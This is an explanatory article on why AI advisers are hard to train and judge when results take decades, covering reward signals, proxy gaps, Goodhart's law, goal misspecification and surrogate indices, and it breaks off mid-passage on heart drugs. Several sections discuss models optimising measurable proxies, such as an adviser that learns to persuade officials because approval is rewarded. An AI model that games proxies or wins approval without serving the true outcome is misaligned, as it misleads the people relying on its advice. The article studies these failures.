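# Training and judging AI advisers when success takes decades to show and cannot be measured directly

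## Why training needs a score, and why good advice may not have one

An AI adviser is a machine-learning system, now usually a large language model, that recommends a course of action to a person or an institution. Developers improve machine-learning systems by scoring what they do. They can quickly score a suggested fix to a computer program by checking whether it works. But advice about a career or a national policy may take decades to turn out well or badly, and even then nobody can say for certain what would have happened without it. AI advisers are therefore hard to train and judge on such questions.

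The *true outcome* of a piece of advice is the result it is meant to improve, such as how people's lives go decades later, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is anything measurable that stands in for the true outcome. The *horizon* is the time between the advice and the result by which people should judge it. When the horizon is long, any score available today is a proxy.

### How a model learns from a score

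A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token and sampling one. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters repeatedly. Each time, the model attempts a task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a number, called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

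Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each right answer sits 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, an answer *y* to a prompt *x* moves the parameters θ by a step proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward, b is a baseline such as that average, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer. The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the answer likelier. The first factor sets how far they move, and whether forwards or backwards. Nothing else about the quality of the answer enters the calculation. If a grader gives high marks to bad answers, training runs just as smoothly and produces a model that gives more of them. An attempt that nobody has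 scored contributes nothing.

Developers get rewards from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to predict how a person would rate an answer, and then grades far more answers than people could read. Developers typically fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the predicted rating. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) dates this approach to 2022–2023 and to OpenAI's InstructGPT. The reward in RLHF is a prediction of approval, which people give or withhold based on what they can see when they read the answer.

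The other source is a *verifiable reward*, which comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards for its R1 model. Zhang recounts that a correct-or-incorrect signal on mathematical problems, without a reward model, was enough to produce a model capable of long chains of reasoning.

### What a clear score makes possible

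On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, dating from 1859. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof would be far too long for any human to check, so Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step in such code follows from the axioms.

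The checking was fast. Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged the results at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*: all 175,187 modules compiled, one independent checker accepted the full proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) A proof checker can determine exactly whether a statement has been proved, but people have to make sure it is the right statement. Part of the communities' work was therefore to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the Riemann Hypothesis and not something that merely resembled it, which they did using a statement in Mathlib that human experts had already vetted.

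All this concerns checking a finished proof, and how Anthropic trained Claude is a separate matter. But a search for proofs needs a check that is quick, exact and inexpensive to run, and so does a training loop. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Their best agent solved 9, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and running Lean on it, solved the same 9, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. A 2.5% success rate would be unacceptable in a careers adviser, but it is good enough in a prover because Lean separates the 9 proofs from the failures and nobody has to act on the failures.

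Even in mathematics the score is incomplete, because Lean scores only correctness. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the formally verified proof as an event of enormous historic significance, but said that getting from there to "rigorous human understanding" would still be arduous. The institute's prize rules cover both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes with understanding.

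### Which step earned the reward

A reward usually arrives at the end of an attempt, and the training algorithm must then assign credit to the steps that came before, a problem called *credit assignment*. By Zhang's figures, a model uses about 500 tokens on an easy school-level mathematics problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 on hard competition problems. Agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools such as a web browser, commonly run for 10 to 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Several standard algorithms give every token in an attempt the same credit. This crude method works for a few hundred tokens, but in a long attempt, one wrong tool call at turn 3 can cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

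Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that try to do better. The most dependable idea among them is to rerun an attempt from a saved state. A developer saves the exact state of the program and its environment just before a step, then continues from there once with the step the model took and once with a different step. If everything after that step follows the same rules in both branches, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of what the step contributed. A developer can do this inside a computer, but nobody can restore a country to its state of ten years ago and try a different policy.

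### Delay, attribution and definition

Long-range advice can lack a usable score for three separate reasons. The result may come late. People may be unable to observe the result, or to attribute it to the advice, since attribution requires knowing the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the advice had not been given or followed. Or nobody may have said precisely what a good result is. These reasons are easy to confuse because all three often apply to the same advice.

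Delay can be the only obstacle to measuring success. For example, a library may want to know which of two storage media will keep its files readable for thirty years. It can put identical files on both, leave them in the same room and compare them bit by bit at the end. Success is exactly defined, and the result for each medium shows what would have happened if the library had chosen that one instead of the other.

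An education ministry might ask a model whether to fund a year of free preschool for four-year-olds from poor families. The ministry ultimately cares about how the children's lives have gone by age 35.

The answer is 31 years away, and by then the minister will have left office and the model will be obsolete. When the children reach 35, some will be doing better than others, but they will have lived through three decades of recessions, school reforms and changes in the labour market. No one will see how the same children would have fared without preschool. The adviser's own contribution is even harder to isolate, since the ministry might have funded the programme anyway. It is also unclear what "how their lives go" means. It includes earnings, and presumably health and staying out of prison, but the ministry has never written down how to weigh these against each other, or whether to count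 the extra hours parents can work because childcare is free.

These problems need different remedies. Waiting solves the delay but not the other two. A randomised trial that assigns children to preschool by lot can estimate what would have happened, on average, without preschool, but it takes just as long and covers only the outcomes someone chose to measure. Carefully defining a good life does not make the results arrive sooner.

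More data may not help with attribution either. Zhang gives a small proof of this for AI agents that also applies to the ministry. Suppose parents work long hours in half the districts of a country, but nobody has recorded which ones. The adviser recommends preschool in exactly those districts, and every child in the country does well. One possible explanation is that children in the long-hours districts would all have done badly without preschool, while preschool would have made no difference elsewhere. In that case, offering preschool everywhere rather than nowhere raises the share of children who do well from half to all. Another is that children in the long-hours districts would have done well regardless, while elsewhere preschool would have replaced better care at home and every child would have done badly. In that case, offering it everywhere lowers the share from all to half. Both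 explanations fit the records, so no statistical method that uses only the recommendations and the results can determine whether preschool helps or harms, however many districts the country has.

### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose, generously, that the ministry settles on earnings as its definition of success and assigns children by lot. How many children does it need? The standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

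n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²,

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of earnings and δ is the difference to detect. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no real effect. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Earnings vary a great deal between people, so let the standard deviation equal the mean. For a 2% change in average earnings, σ/δ is then 50, and n comes to about 39,200 in each group.

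A 2% effect on a $50,000 salary is $1,000 a year, which is well worth having from advice that costs almost nothing to give. But detecting that effect takes a trial of about 78,400 people in total, and halving the effect quadruples the number. If only half of the people who receive career advice act on it, the average effect halves, and the trial needs about 314,000 people, or 157,000 per group.

That gives one comparison between two options, but training a model takes a great many. With a ten-year wait for each result, a developer can revise an adviser three times in thirty years. With the ministry's 31-year wait, thirty years is too short for even one revision. In ten years, the faster of the two proof checkers, running without a break, could check the whole proof of the Riemann Hypothesis about 1.6 million times. Running many trials side by side is of limited help. Testing fifty versions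 of an adviser at once, with 39,200 people each, would take nearly two million people, and the developer still could not use the first result to design the second version.

The effects of national policy are even harder to measure. A ministry can introduce preschool in some districts before others and compare them, but a country that raises its retirement age or joins a currency union does so once, as a whole. That leaves a single case, so sample-size formulas don't apply.

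### The proxy gap

Since the ministry cannot wait, it will choose its adviser by something it can measure sooner, such as the children's test scores at age six. The cost of doing so has an exact definition. Let Π be the set of advisers it could choose from. For each adviser π in Π, let V(π) be the true outcome on average if the ministry follows that adviser, and let U(π) be the average value of the proxy. Write π_V for the adviser with the highest V and π_U for the one with the highest U. The *proxy gap* is

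V(π_V) − V(π_U),

the true outcome lost by choosing the adviser that does best on the proxy instead of the one that does best on what matters. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the same adviser comes top on both. A made-up example shows how it works, with the true outcome narrowed to earnings for simplicity.

| Adviser's recommendation | Test scores at six (proxy) | Earnings at 35 (true outcome) |
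|---|---|---|
| Preschool built around test practice | +0.40 standard deviations | +1% |
| Preschool with home visits to parents | +0.25 standard deviations | +3% |
| No programme | 0 | 0 |

Going by test scores, the ministry picks the first adviser and loses two percentage points of earnings. The scores correctly rank both programmes above having none. They fail only at the top of the ranking, where the ministry makes its choice.

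If the proxy is on the same scale as the true outcome and the two differ by at most ε for every adviser in Π, then V(π_V) ≤ U(π_V) + ε ≤ U(π_U) + ε ≤ V(π_U) + 2ε, so the proxy gap is at most 2ε. The ε limit is hard to meet because it must hold for every adviser in Π. Training searches through an enormous number of possible advisers, and the more it searches, the more likely it is to find one for which the proxy is badly wrong. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target, usually arises this way.

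Nobody can calculate the gap without knowing V, and V has not been defined. If parents' working hours count as part of the true outcome, V changes, and so do the best adviser and the size of the gap.

### Christiano's argument about trial and error

In his post *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares two goals. The first is to convince Bob to vote for Alice. Christiano could try many ways of persuading Bob and see which ones work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for whatever will win his vote. Both methods are powerful for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. The second goal is to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano argues that trial and error cannot do this, and that the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it will lead to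 good outcomes. Data still help, but only someone who understands the problem knows what to conclude from them.

Christiano's other examples contrast reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising a person's reported life satisfaction with helping that person live a good life. Few of these problems come from delay, so faster results wouldn't solve most of them. A police force can find out this year whether reported crime has fallen, but that figure leaves out crimes nobody reports. Reported life satisfaction leaves open the question of what a good life is. Where delay is the only obstacle, as with the library's storage media, his claim is too strong, because trial and error works there, though slowly.

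The ministry is in Bob's position. Within weeks, officials will accept or reject the model's recommendation and rate it. A developer can easily train on either signal, and will get a model that is good at persuading officials. Neither signal measures whether preschool was the right choice.

Christiano thinks machine learning widens this existing imbalance by making it possible to try vast numbers of strategies. People would respond by building proxies for what they care about, and for a while they could patch the proxies as problems appeared. Eventually, he argues, the patching would become too complex for human reasoning and would itself be done by trial and error towards some easily measured goal. This is a forecast with no experiment behind it, and Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was instead that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.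 The researcher Carl Shulman then doubted that the forecast's state of partial alignment could last, since people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage.

By this argument, an AI adviser can work only if it understands why preschool changes lives and can explain this before the children grow up. It is unclear whether developers can produce that understanding without ever scoring the long-term results. One possibility, which Richard Ngo suggested in reply, is to train a model's reasoning on quick tasks and rely on it to transfer to slow ones.

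## Writing down what the advice should achieve

Before developers can train the education ministry's adviser, or the ministry can judge it, somebody has to write down what its advice should achieve. In the terms of the proxy gap, that means defining V, the average true outcome under each adviser. The definition must specify whose lives count, which aspects of those lives, over what period, compared with what alternative, and how much less later benefits count. A wrong answer to any of these leads to *goal misspecification*, where a system's objective differs from what its designers want.

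### Five questions about preschool

| Question | One answer the ministry could give | What anyone could ever measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count? | The children who get a place, and their parents | Nothing, since this is a choice |
| Which aspects? | Earnings, health, time in prison, parents' working hours | Earnings, prison and hours from records, and health in part, but not how much each is worth |
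| Over what period? | From age 4 to age 35 | Each year's results as they arrive, the last after 31 years |
| Compared with what? | Giving parents the same money in cash | The average difference, if the ministry assigns families by lot, but never the difference for one child |
| How do present and future weigh? | Benefits lose 3.5% of their value for each year of delay | Nothing, apart from forecasts that feed into the rate |

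A simple way to combine the answers is

V(π) = E[ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ Σₖ aₖ (xᵢₖₜ(π) − xᵢₖₜ(0)) / (1 + r)ᵗ ].

Here xᵢₖₜ(π) is how person i fares on aspect k in year t if the ministry follows adviser π, and xᵢₖₜ(0) is how the same person would have fared under the alternative. The weights wᵢ and aₖ set how much each person and each aspect count, r is the discount rate, and E is an average over chance. Records and trials can supply averages for the measurable x terms. The rest of the formula consists of decisions. The choice of alternative never changes which of two programmes ranks higher, because the formula subtracts the same amount from both, but it determines whether either is worth the money.

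Choosing the weights wᵢ requires deciding whom the adviser works for. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account everyone it affects. A preschool programme that hires teachers away from primary schools could advance the ministry's stated aim but harm children whom that aim doesn't cover.

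Counting everyone still leaves the question of how to combine their interests. A utilitarian formula sums everyone's wellbeing with equal weight, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, includes only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Voting doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose three officials rank test practice, home visits and longer childcare hours. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers visits, then hours, then tests, and the third prefers hours, then tests, then visits. Two of the three prefer tests to visits, two prefer visits to hours, and two prefer hours to tests, so each option loses to another by majority vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few modest conditions, no method of combining individual rankings avoids every problem of this kind unless it lets one person decide.

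Korinek and Balwit propose using only the comparisons on which people broadly agree. For example, all three officials may rank every programme above having none. The adviser would then have to respect that ranking, but the choice among the three programmes would remain open.

### What a discount rate decides

At a discount rate of r, a benefit of B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today. A benefit of 1 million in 30 years is worth about 640,000 today at a rate of 1.5%, 356,000 at 3.5% and 131,000 at 7%. A preschool programme that costs 300,000 and produces that benefit is a good investment at the two lower rates but not at 7%.

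The rate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a training scheme for parents costs the same as preschool and yields 200,000 after five years. At 3.5%, that is worth about 168,000, less than half as much as preschool. At 7%, it is worth about 143,000, which is more than preschool. The two are worth the same at a rate of about 6.6%. An adviser could predict the effects of both programmes perfectly and still recommend the wrong one because someone set the wrong rate.

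Economists often calculate the discount rate as r = δ + ηg. Here δ is how much less wellbeing counts because it comes later, g is the expected growth in people's income, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With δ at 0.5%, η at 1.5 and g at 2%, r is 3.5%. We can check the forecast g against later data, but δ is an ethical judgement, and η largely is too. Someone who thinks a person's wellbeing matters equally at 5 and at 35 will set δ to zero. The growth term, ηg, makes more sense for money than for health, since a year free of illness may be worth as much in a richer country, so using a single rate for every aspect of a life is a simplification.

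A high discount rate would make the adviser easier to train, because early results would then make up most of the score, but that is a poor reason to choose one.

### The cost of leaving something out

However carefully the ministry answers the five questions, it will forget something that people value, or leave it out because nobody can measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission does serious damage. It describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises continuously with each of them. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and no attribute can fall below its own floor. A machine receives an objective that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

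If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these attributes were still above that value. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective. This would raise the objective, so the state was not final.

An attribute's floor might still be an acceptable level, so the main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. For any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually push utility below it if the floor of even one ignored attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every such objective exactly when, for each level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or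 undesirable.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let x be children's test scores and y their health. Both start at 0, and a fixed budget requires x + y ≤ 0. Let utility be U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that each further gain adds less and each further loss subtracts more. Utility starts at −2, the best the budget allows, and higher test scores can add at most 1 to it. An adviser whose objective contains only test scores moves resources from health to scores until health reaches its floor, the lowest value it can take. Utility ends at about −3.1 if the floor is −1, about −20 if it is −3, and about −22,000 if it is −10.

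If U is x + y instead, each unit of health lost is matched by a gain of one unit in test scores, which people value just as much, so utility stays at 0 and the omission does no harm. This case fails the compactness condition because the adviser can push scores up and health down forever without making anyone worse off.

The model's conclusion depends most on the assumption that attributes always compete, so that lowering an ignored attribute always makes room for more of the others. One referee made a similar point in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), writing that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". Real attributes can support each other. If sick children learn less, an adviser whose only objective is raising test scores would do better by keeping children healthy, at least up to the point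 where better health stops raising scores. The danger is greatest for things that take money or time and contribute nothing to the objective, such as a four-year-old's play.

The damage may also follow a period of real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the objective contains only revenue and quality, and the system raises them together while the other two fall together, the total climbs to 20 when all four equal 5. A pilot that ended at this point would look like a success, but the total then drops to about 14.1, below where it started.

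Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. One is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out. A NeurIPS referee objected that the world changes anyway. For example, a machine that must keep a growing tree at a constant height has to keep cutting it. The other repair is to revise the objective often, so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can react. The same referee pointed out that choosing those attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew it could give it to the machine. The repair also assumes that people can see the current state of the world at every revision, but the ministry will not see the children's adult lives for decades.

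### Two machines with a government's objective

Researchers have trained machines to design economic policy in several projects. One team wrote its own objective, while another based its objective on the votes of the people affected.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The agents differ in building skill, and each learns to maximise the value of its after-tax income minus the burden of its labour. A planner, which also learns, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner's reward is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is total income before tax, and equality rises as the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality, falls (Tacchetti,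 Koster and colleagues, 2025, in the review *Deep mechanism design*).

The team first tested the method on a much simpler economy with a single round of decisions, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. The planner learned nearly the same rates. In the full simulation, its taxes raised the product of productivity and equality by more than 12% over the Saez tax with four agents, and by 8.6% with ten. The comparison was fair because Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula whichever assumption about people's response to taxes worked best. The planner's taxes still did better when the agents found ways to pay less, such as shifting income between years to keep more of it in low-rate brackets.

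An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than with no taxes. The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity, so it rose by 31% (1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31). Judged on productivity alone, the same taxes would count as an 11% loss. Multiplying the two measures means that doubling equality makes up for halving productivity, a weighting the designers chose. Zheng and colleagues also tried a utilitarian objective. Under that objective, the Saez tax always beat a simplified US federal tax, but the order often reversed under productivity times equality.

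The objective does not account for how hard the agents work to earn their coins. The simulation also has no schools, illness or old age, so the planner cannot affect them. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy, and Tacchetti and colleagues add that a simulation's results are only as valid as its model is plausible. The planner could also observe ten years of consequences repeatedly before settling on its taxes, an advantage no ministry has.

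In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let players choose instead. In their online game, one player in each group of four received 10 coins per round and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a set of rules divided it up. If the rules divide the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

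The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had behaved and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rules that won the most votes from these imitations, tested the rules on new people, and used the results to improve the imitations. In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rules and ten under rival rules, then voted on which rules to play under again for money.

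| Rival rules | Share of votes for the AI's rules |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rules trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |

The AI's rules mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, which helped poorer players, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's rules had no reliable lead over the third rival. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also tested 61 experienced players as referees. After about an hour of training, they divided the fund and earned £2 per vote. New players preferred the AI's rules to these human referees by 63.3% to 36.7%.

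Using votes meant the researchers did not have to decide how much production to give up for equality, but voting has limits. It counts only how many people prefer each option, and Koster and colleagues warn that a majority could use such a system against a minority. It also leaves out anyone who is not in the game. Players voted after trying both sets of rules for a few minutes each, but nobody can experience childhood both with and without preschool before voting on it, and the four-year-olds whom preschool affects most cannot vote. The team states that its results do not support "AI government", and that elected people should decide which policies to adopt.

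### Repairing an incomplete objective

The most familiar remedy is to use several metrics at once. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes four causes of failure: people pick data because it is easy to get; a measure that tracks the goal in ordinary cases tracks it less well among the highest scorers; people paid to raise a measure find ways to do so that don't advance the goal; and the goal itself is unclear or contradictory. Schools have this last problem because they are supposed to produce employable, satisfied, curious and well-informed adults, and these aims can conflict. Manheim puts delay in the same category, because when results arrive too late to capture, planners use earlier ones whose connection to the goal is often unknown.

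Combining imperfect measures helps because a programme that games one of them may do badly on another. An earlier version, Manheim (2020), *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also recommends working out how each measure causes or reflects the goal, and imagining how someone would game a measure before adopting it. He also suggests secrecy, but this works poorly in machine learning because training moves a model towards whatever scores well, even if the model has no information about what the score measures.

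Using several metrics still means optimising one objective, with a longer list of attributes, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies as long as the list is incomplete. In their content example, optimising any pair of attributes eventually lowers utility. A fixed list also becomes outdated. If the public comes to care about loneliness twenty years into the programme, the ministry cannot go back and record how lonely the children were at six. It can reduce this risk by collecting more data than it currently needs and choosing some of the metrics later, but only from what it has recorded.

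*Inverse reward design*, a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written objective as evidence about the real one. The machine assumes that designers wrote an objective that worked well in the situations they had in mind. It then asks which true objectives could have led them to write it, using Bayes' rule:

P(true objective | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true objective) × P(true objective).

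Suppose the ministry wrote "raise test scores" while thinking of ordinary preschools, where scores and health rise together. It was just as likely to write this if it cared only about scores as if it cared equally about scores and health, so a machine that gave those two readings even odds beforehand still does after seeing the instruction. The machine must then choose between two programmes. Intensive test practice raises scores by 0.40 and lowers health by 0.40, so it is worth 0.40 on the first reading, 0 on the second and 0.20 on average. Home visits raise scores by 0.25 and leave health unchanged, so they are worth 0.25 on both readings. The machine therefore picks home visits, although it would have picked test practice if it had taken the instruction literally.

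The method protects against an omission only if the machine's model includes the missing attribute as a possibility. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares written objectives to contracts, which never cover every situation and depend on structures outside the text to fill the gaps. It proposes building AI that can fill gaps as people do.

Changing values cause a different problem for inverse reward design, because the basic method assumes one fixed true objective. If the ministry writes a new objective in twenty years, the machine will treat both versions as evidence of the same objective and produce a compromise that neither government wanted. A developer could model the true objective as changing over time, but would then have to specify how fast it changes and whether advice given today should serve today's values or those of 2057.

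The third remedy is to leave value choices to people. The adviser predicts the effects on earnings, health and parents' hours separately, and officials or voters decide how to weigh them. This suits the preschool decision best, because it stops developers from settling political questions by choosing a formula. Somebody still has to specify which effects the adviser reports. The remedy also makes a poor training signal, because training requires comparing millions of answers, and officials don't have time to weigh the effects for each comparison.

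Leaving the choice to people keeps the objective up to date only for decisions they can still change. Voters can reconsider the programme for each new intake of four-year-olds, but earlier intakes have already gone through a programme based on a previous electorate's priorities. Korinek and Balwit note that even a perfectly altruistic person who carries out society's wishes becomes a dictator if those wishes change and no democratic process can correct that person.

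Advice can also change the values by which people later judge it. One of the NeurIPS referees doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences at all, and career advice shows why. If an adviser steers a student into medicine, the student may care at fifty about the things doctors care about, and be grateful. If the adviser had suggested music instead, the same student might have come to care about other things and been just as grateful. The student would call the advice good in either case, so asking at fifty would not show which career was better.

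## Choosing early measures to stand in for the late result

Suppose the ministry settles the value questions for now by counting only earnings at 35. It still needs an earlier measure. Similarly, cancer researchers often judge a drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes too long to measure. A *surrogate* is an early proxy that researchers use, under stated statistical assumptions, to estimate a late effect. A *surrogate index* is a prediction of the late outcome built from several early measures. With a good index, the ministry could compare preschool programmes after a year or two, and a developer could reward a model for recommending programmes that raise the index.

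### Building the index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data, each with a gap. The new experiment records who got the programme and how they did early on, but not the late outcome. The old data record early measures and the late outcome for other people, but need not show who took part in any programme. For preschool, the old data could be the school and tax records of people who are now 35. The procedure has three steps:

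1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts earnings at 35 from early measures, such as attendance and test scores, and from background facts, such as parents' education.
2. Use the model to predict earnings at 35 for every child in the new experiment, with and without the programme.
3. Subtract the average prediction for children without the programme from the average for children with it. The difference is the estimated effect on earnings at 35.

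If the model is linear, the estimated effect is a weighted sum of the changes in the early measures. Suppose each percentage point of attendance predicts 0.5% more earnings, and each standard deviation of test scores predicts 4% more. A programme that raises attendance by 4 points and scores by 0.25 standard deviations then has an estimated effect on earnings of 4 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 4% = 3%. The weights come from the old data, so officials don't have to guess how much attendance matters compared with test scores.

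Using several measures makes the index harder to game, as with Manheim's combined metrics. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. In old data from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. Clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error.

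An index can also give a more precise estimate than the late outcome would, because it leaves out much of the luck that affects people's earnings. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long trials and found that its standard errors averaged 52% of those from the late outcomes. A trial that measured late outcomes directly would need about 3.7 times as many people to be that precise (1/0.52² ≈ 3.7). The smaller sample matters to a ministry that would otherwise need 78,400 children, although a precise estimate can still be wrong.

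### The assumptions behind it

Let A be 1 for a child who gets the programme and 0 for a child who does not. S stands for the early measures, X for background facts, Y for the late outcome, and G for the data set a person belongs to (old or new). Y(1) and Y(0) are what a child would earn with and without the programme, and S(1) and S(0) are the early measures in each case. The symbol ⫫ means "is statistically independent of".

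| Assumption | In symbols | In the preschool trial |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A ⫫ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment | A lottery decides who gets a place |
| Surrogacy | A ⫫ Y given S and X, in the experiment | Among children with the same background, attendance and scores, those who had the programme later earn the same on average as those who did not |
| Comparability | G ⫫ Y given S and X | Children with the same background, attendance and scores go on to earn the same in the new generation as in the old one |

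The old data must also include people who resemble the children in the experiment. If all these conditions hold, the programme's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the late outcome.

The ministry can guarantee random assignment by running a lottery. Surrogacy is much harder to satisfy. As Bernard and colleagues explain, the programme's whole effect must pass through the early measures, and no unrecorded cause may influence both those measures and the late outcome. Family support probably violates the second condition by helping children both attend preschool and earn more as adults.

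Comparability becomes less plausible as the horizon lengthens. People who are 35 now were four in a different economy, and an index built from their data assumes that attendance and test scores still lead to the same earnings. Later events in the old data can also mislead. If schools used to give extra help to pupils who had attended preschool regularly, and this help raised their earnings, the index will count that gain as an effect of attendance. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) warns that an index built this way tends to overestimate the effect of a new treatment.

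Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications in these two data sets. The experiment recorded who got the programme and the old data recorded what people earned, but neither recorded both. More data of either kind therefore could not show whether children with the same early measures go on to earn different amounts depending on whether they took part.

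### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the ministry builds an index from attendance alone and tries a programme whose strict rules raise attendance by 4 points. At 0.5% per point, the index predicts a 2% gain in earnings. But the rules also make some children dislike school and drop out, which lowers average earnings by 3%. The true effect is 2% − 3% = −1%, so a ministry that relied on the index would fund a programme that reduces earnings.

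In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves an early measure that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. A bigger trial would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the treatment's effect on the early measure.

A limit on the size of the other route would show how far the index could be from the true effect. Suppose comparability holds and, among children with the same background and early measures, the earnings gap between those with and without the programme is at most c. Athey and colleagues' formula then implies that the true effect is within c of the index. If the index predicts 2% and c is 3%, the true effect lies between −1% and +5%. The range is narrower if the early measures almost identify which children had the programme. Without a limit on the earnings gap, and if the outcome can take any value, the data cannot rule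 out an effect of any size. The limit has to come from knowledge of how the programme works, and the index was meant to reduce the need for that knowledge.

The best-known medical example involves heart drugs. A heart attack can leave a patient with extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to stop these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Suppressing the beats therefore looked like a way to save lives. One drug that suppressed them, flecainide, had been on the US market since 1985 for a related condition, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

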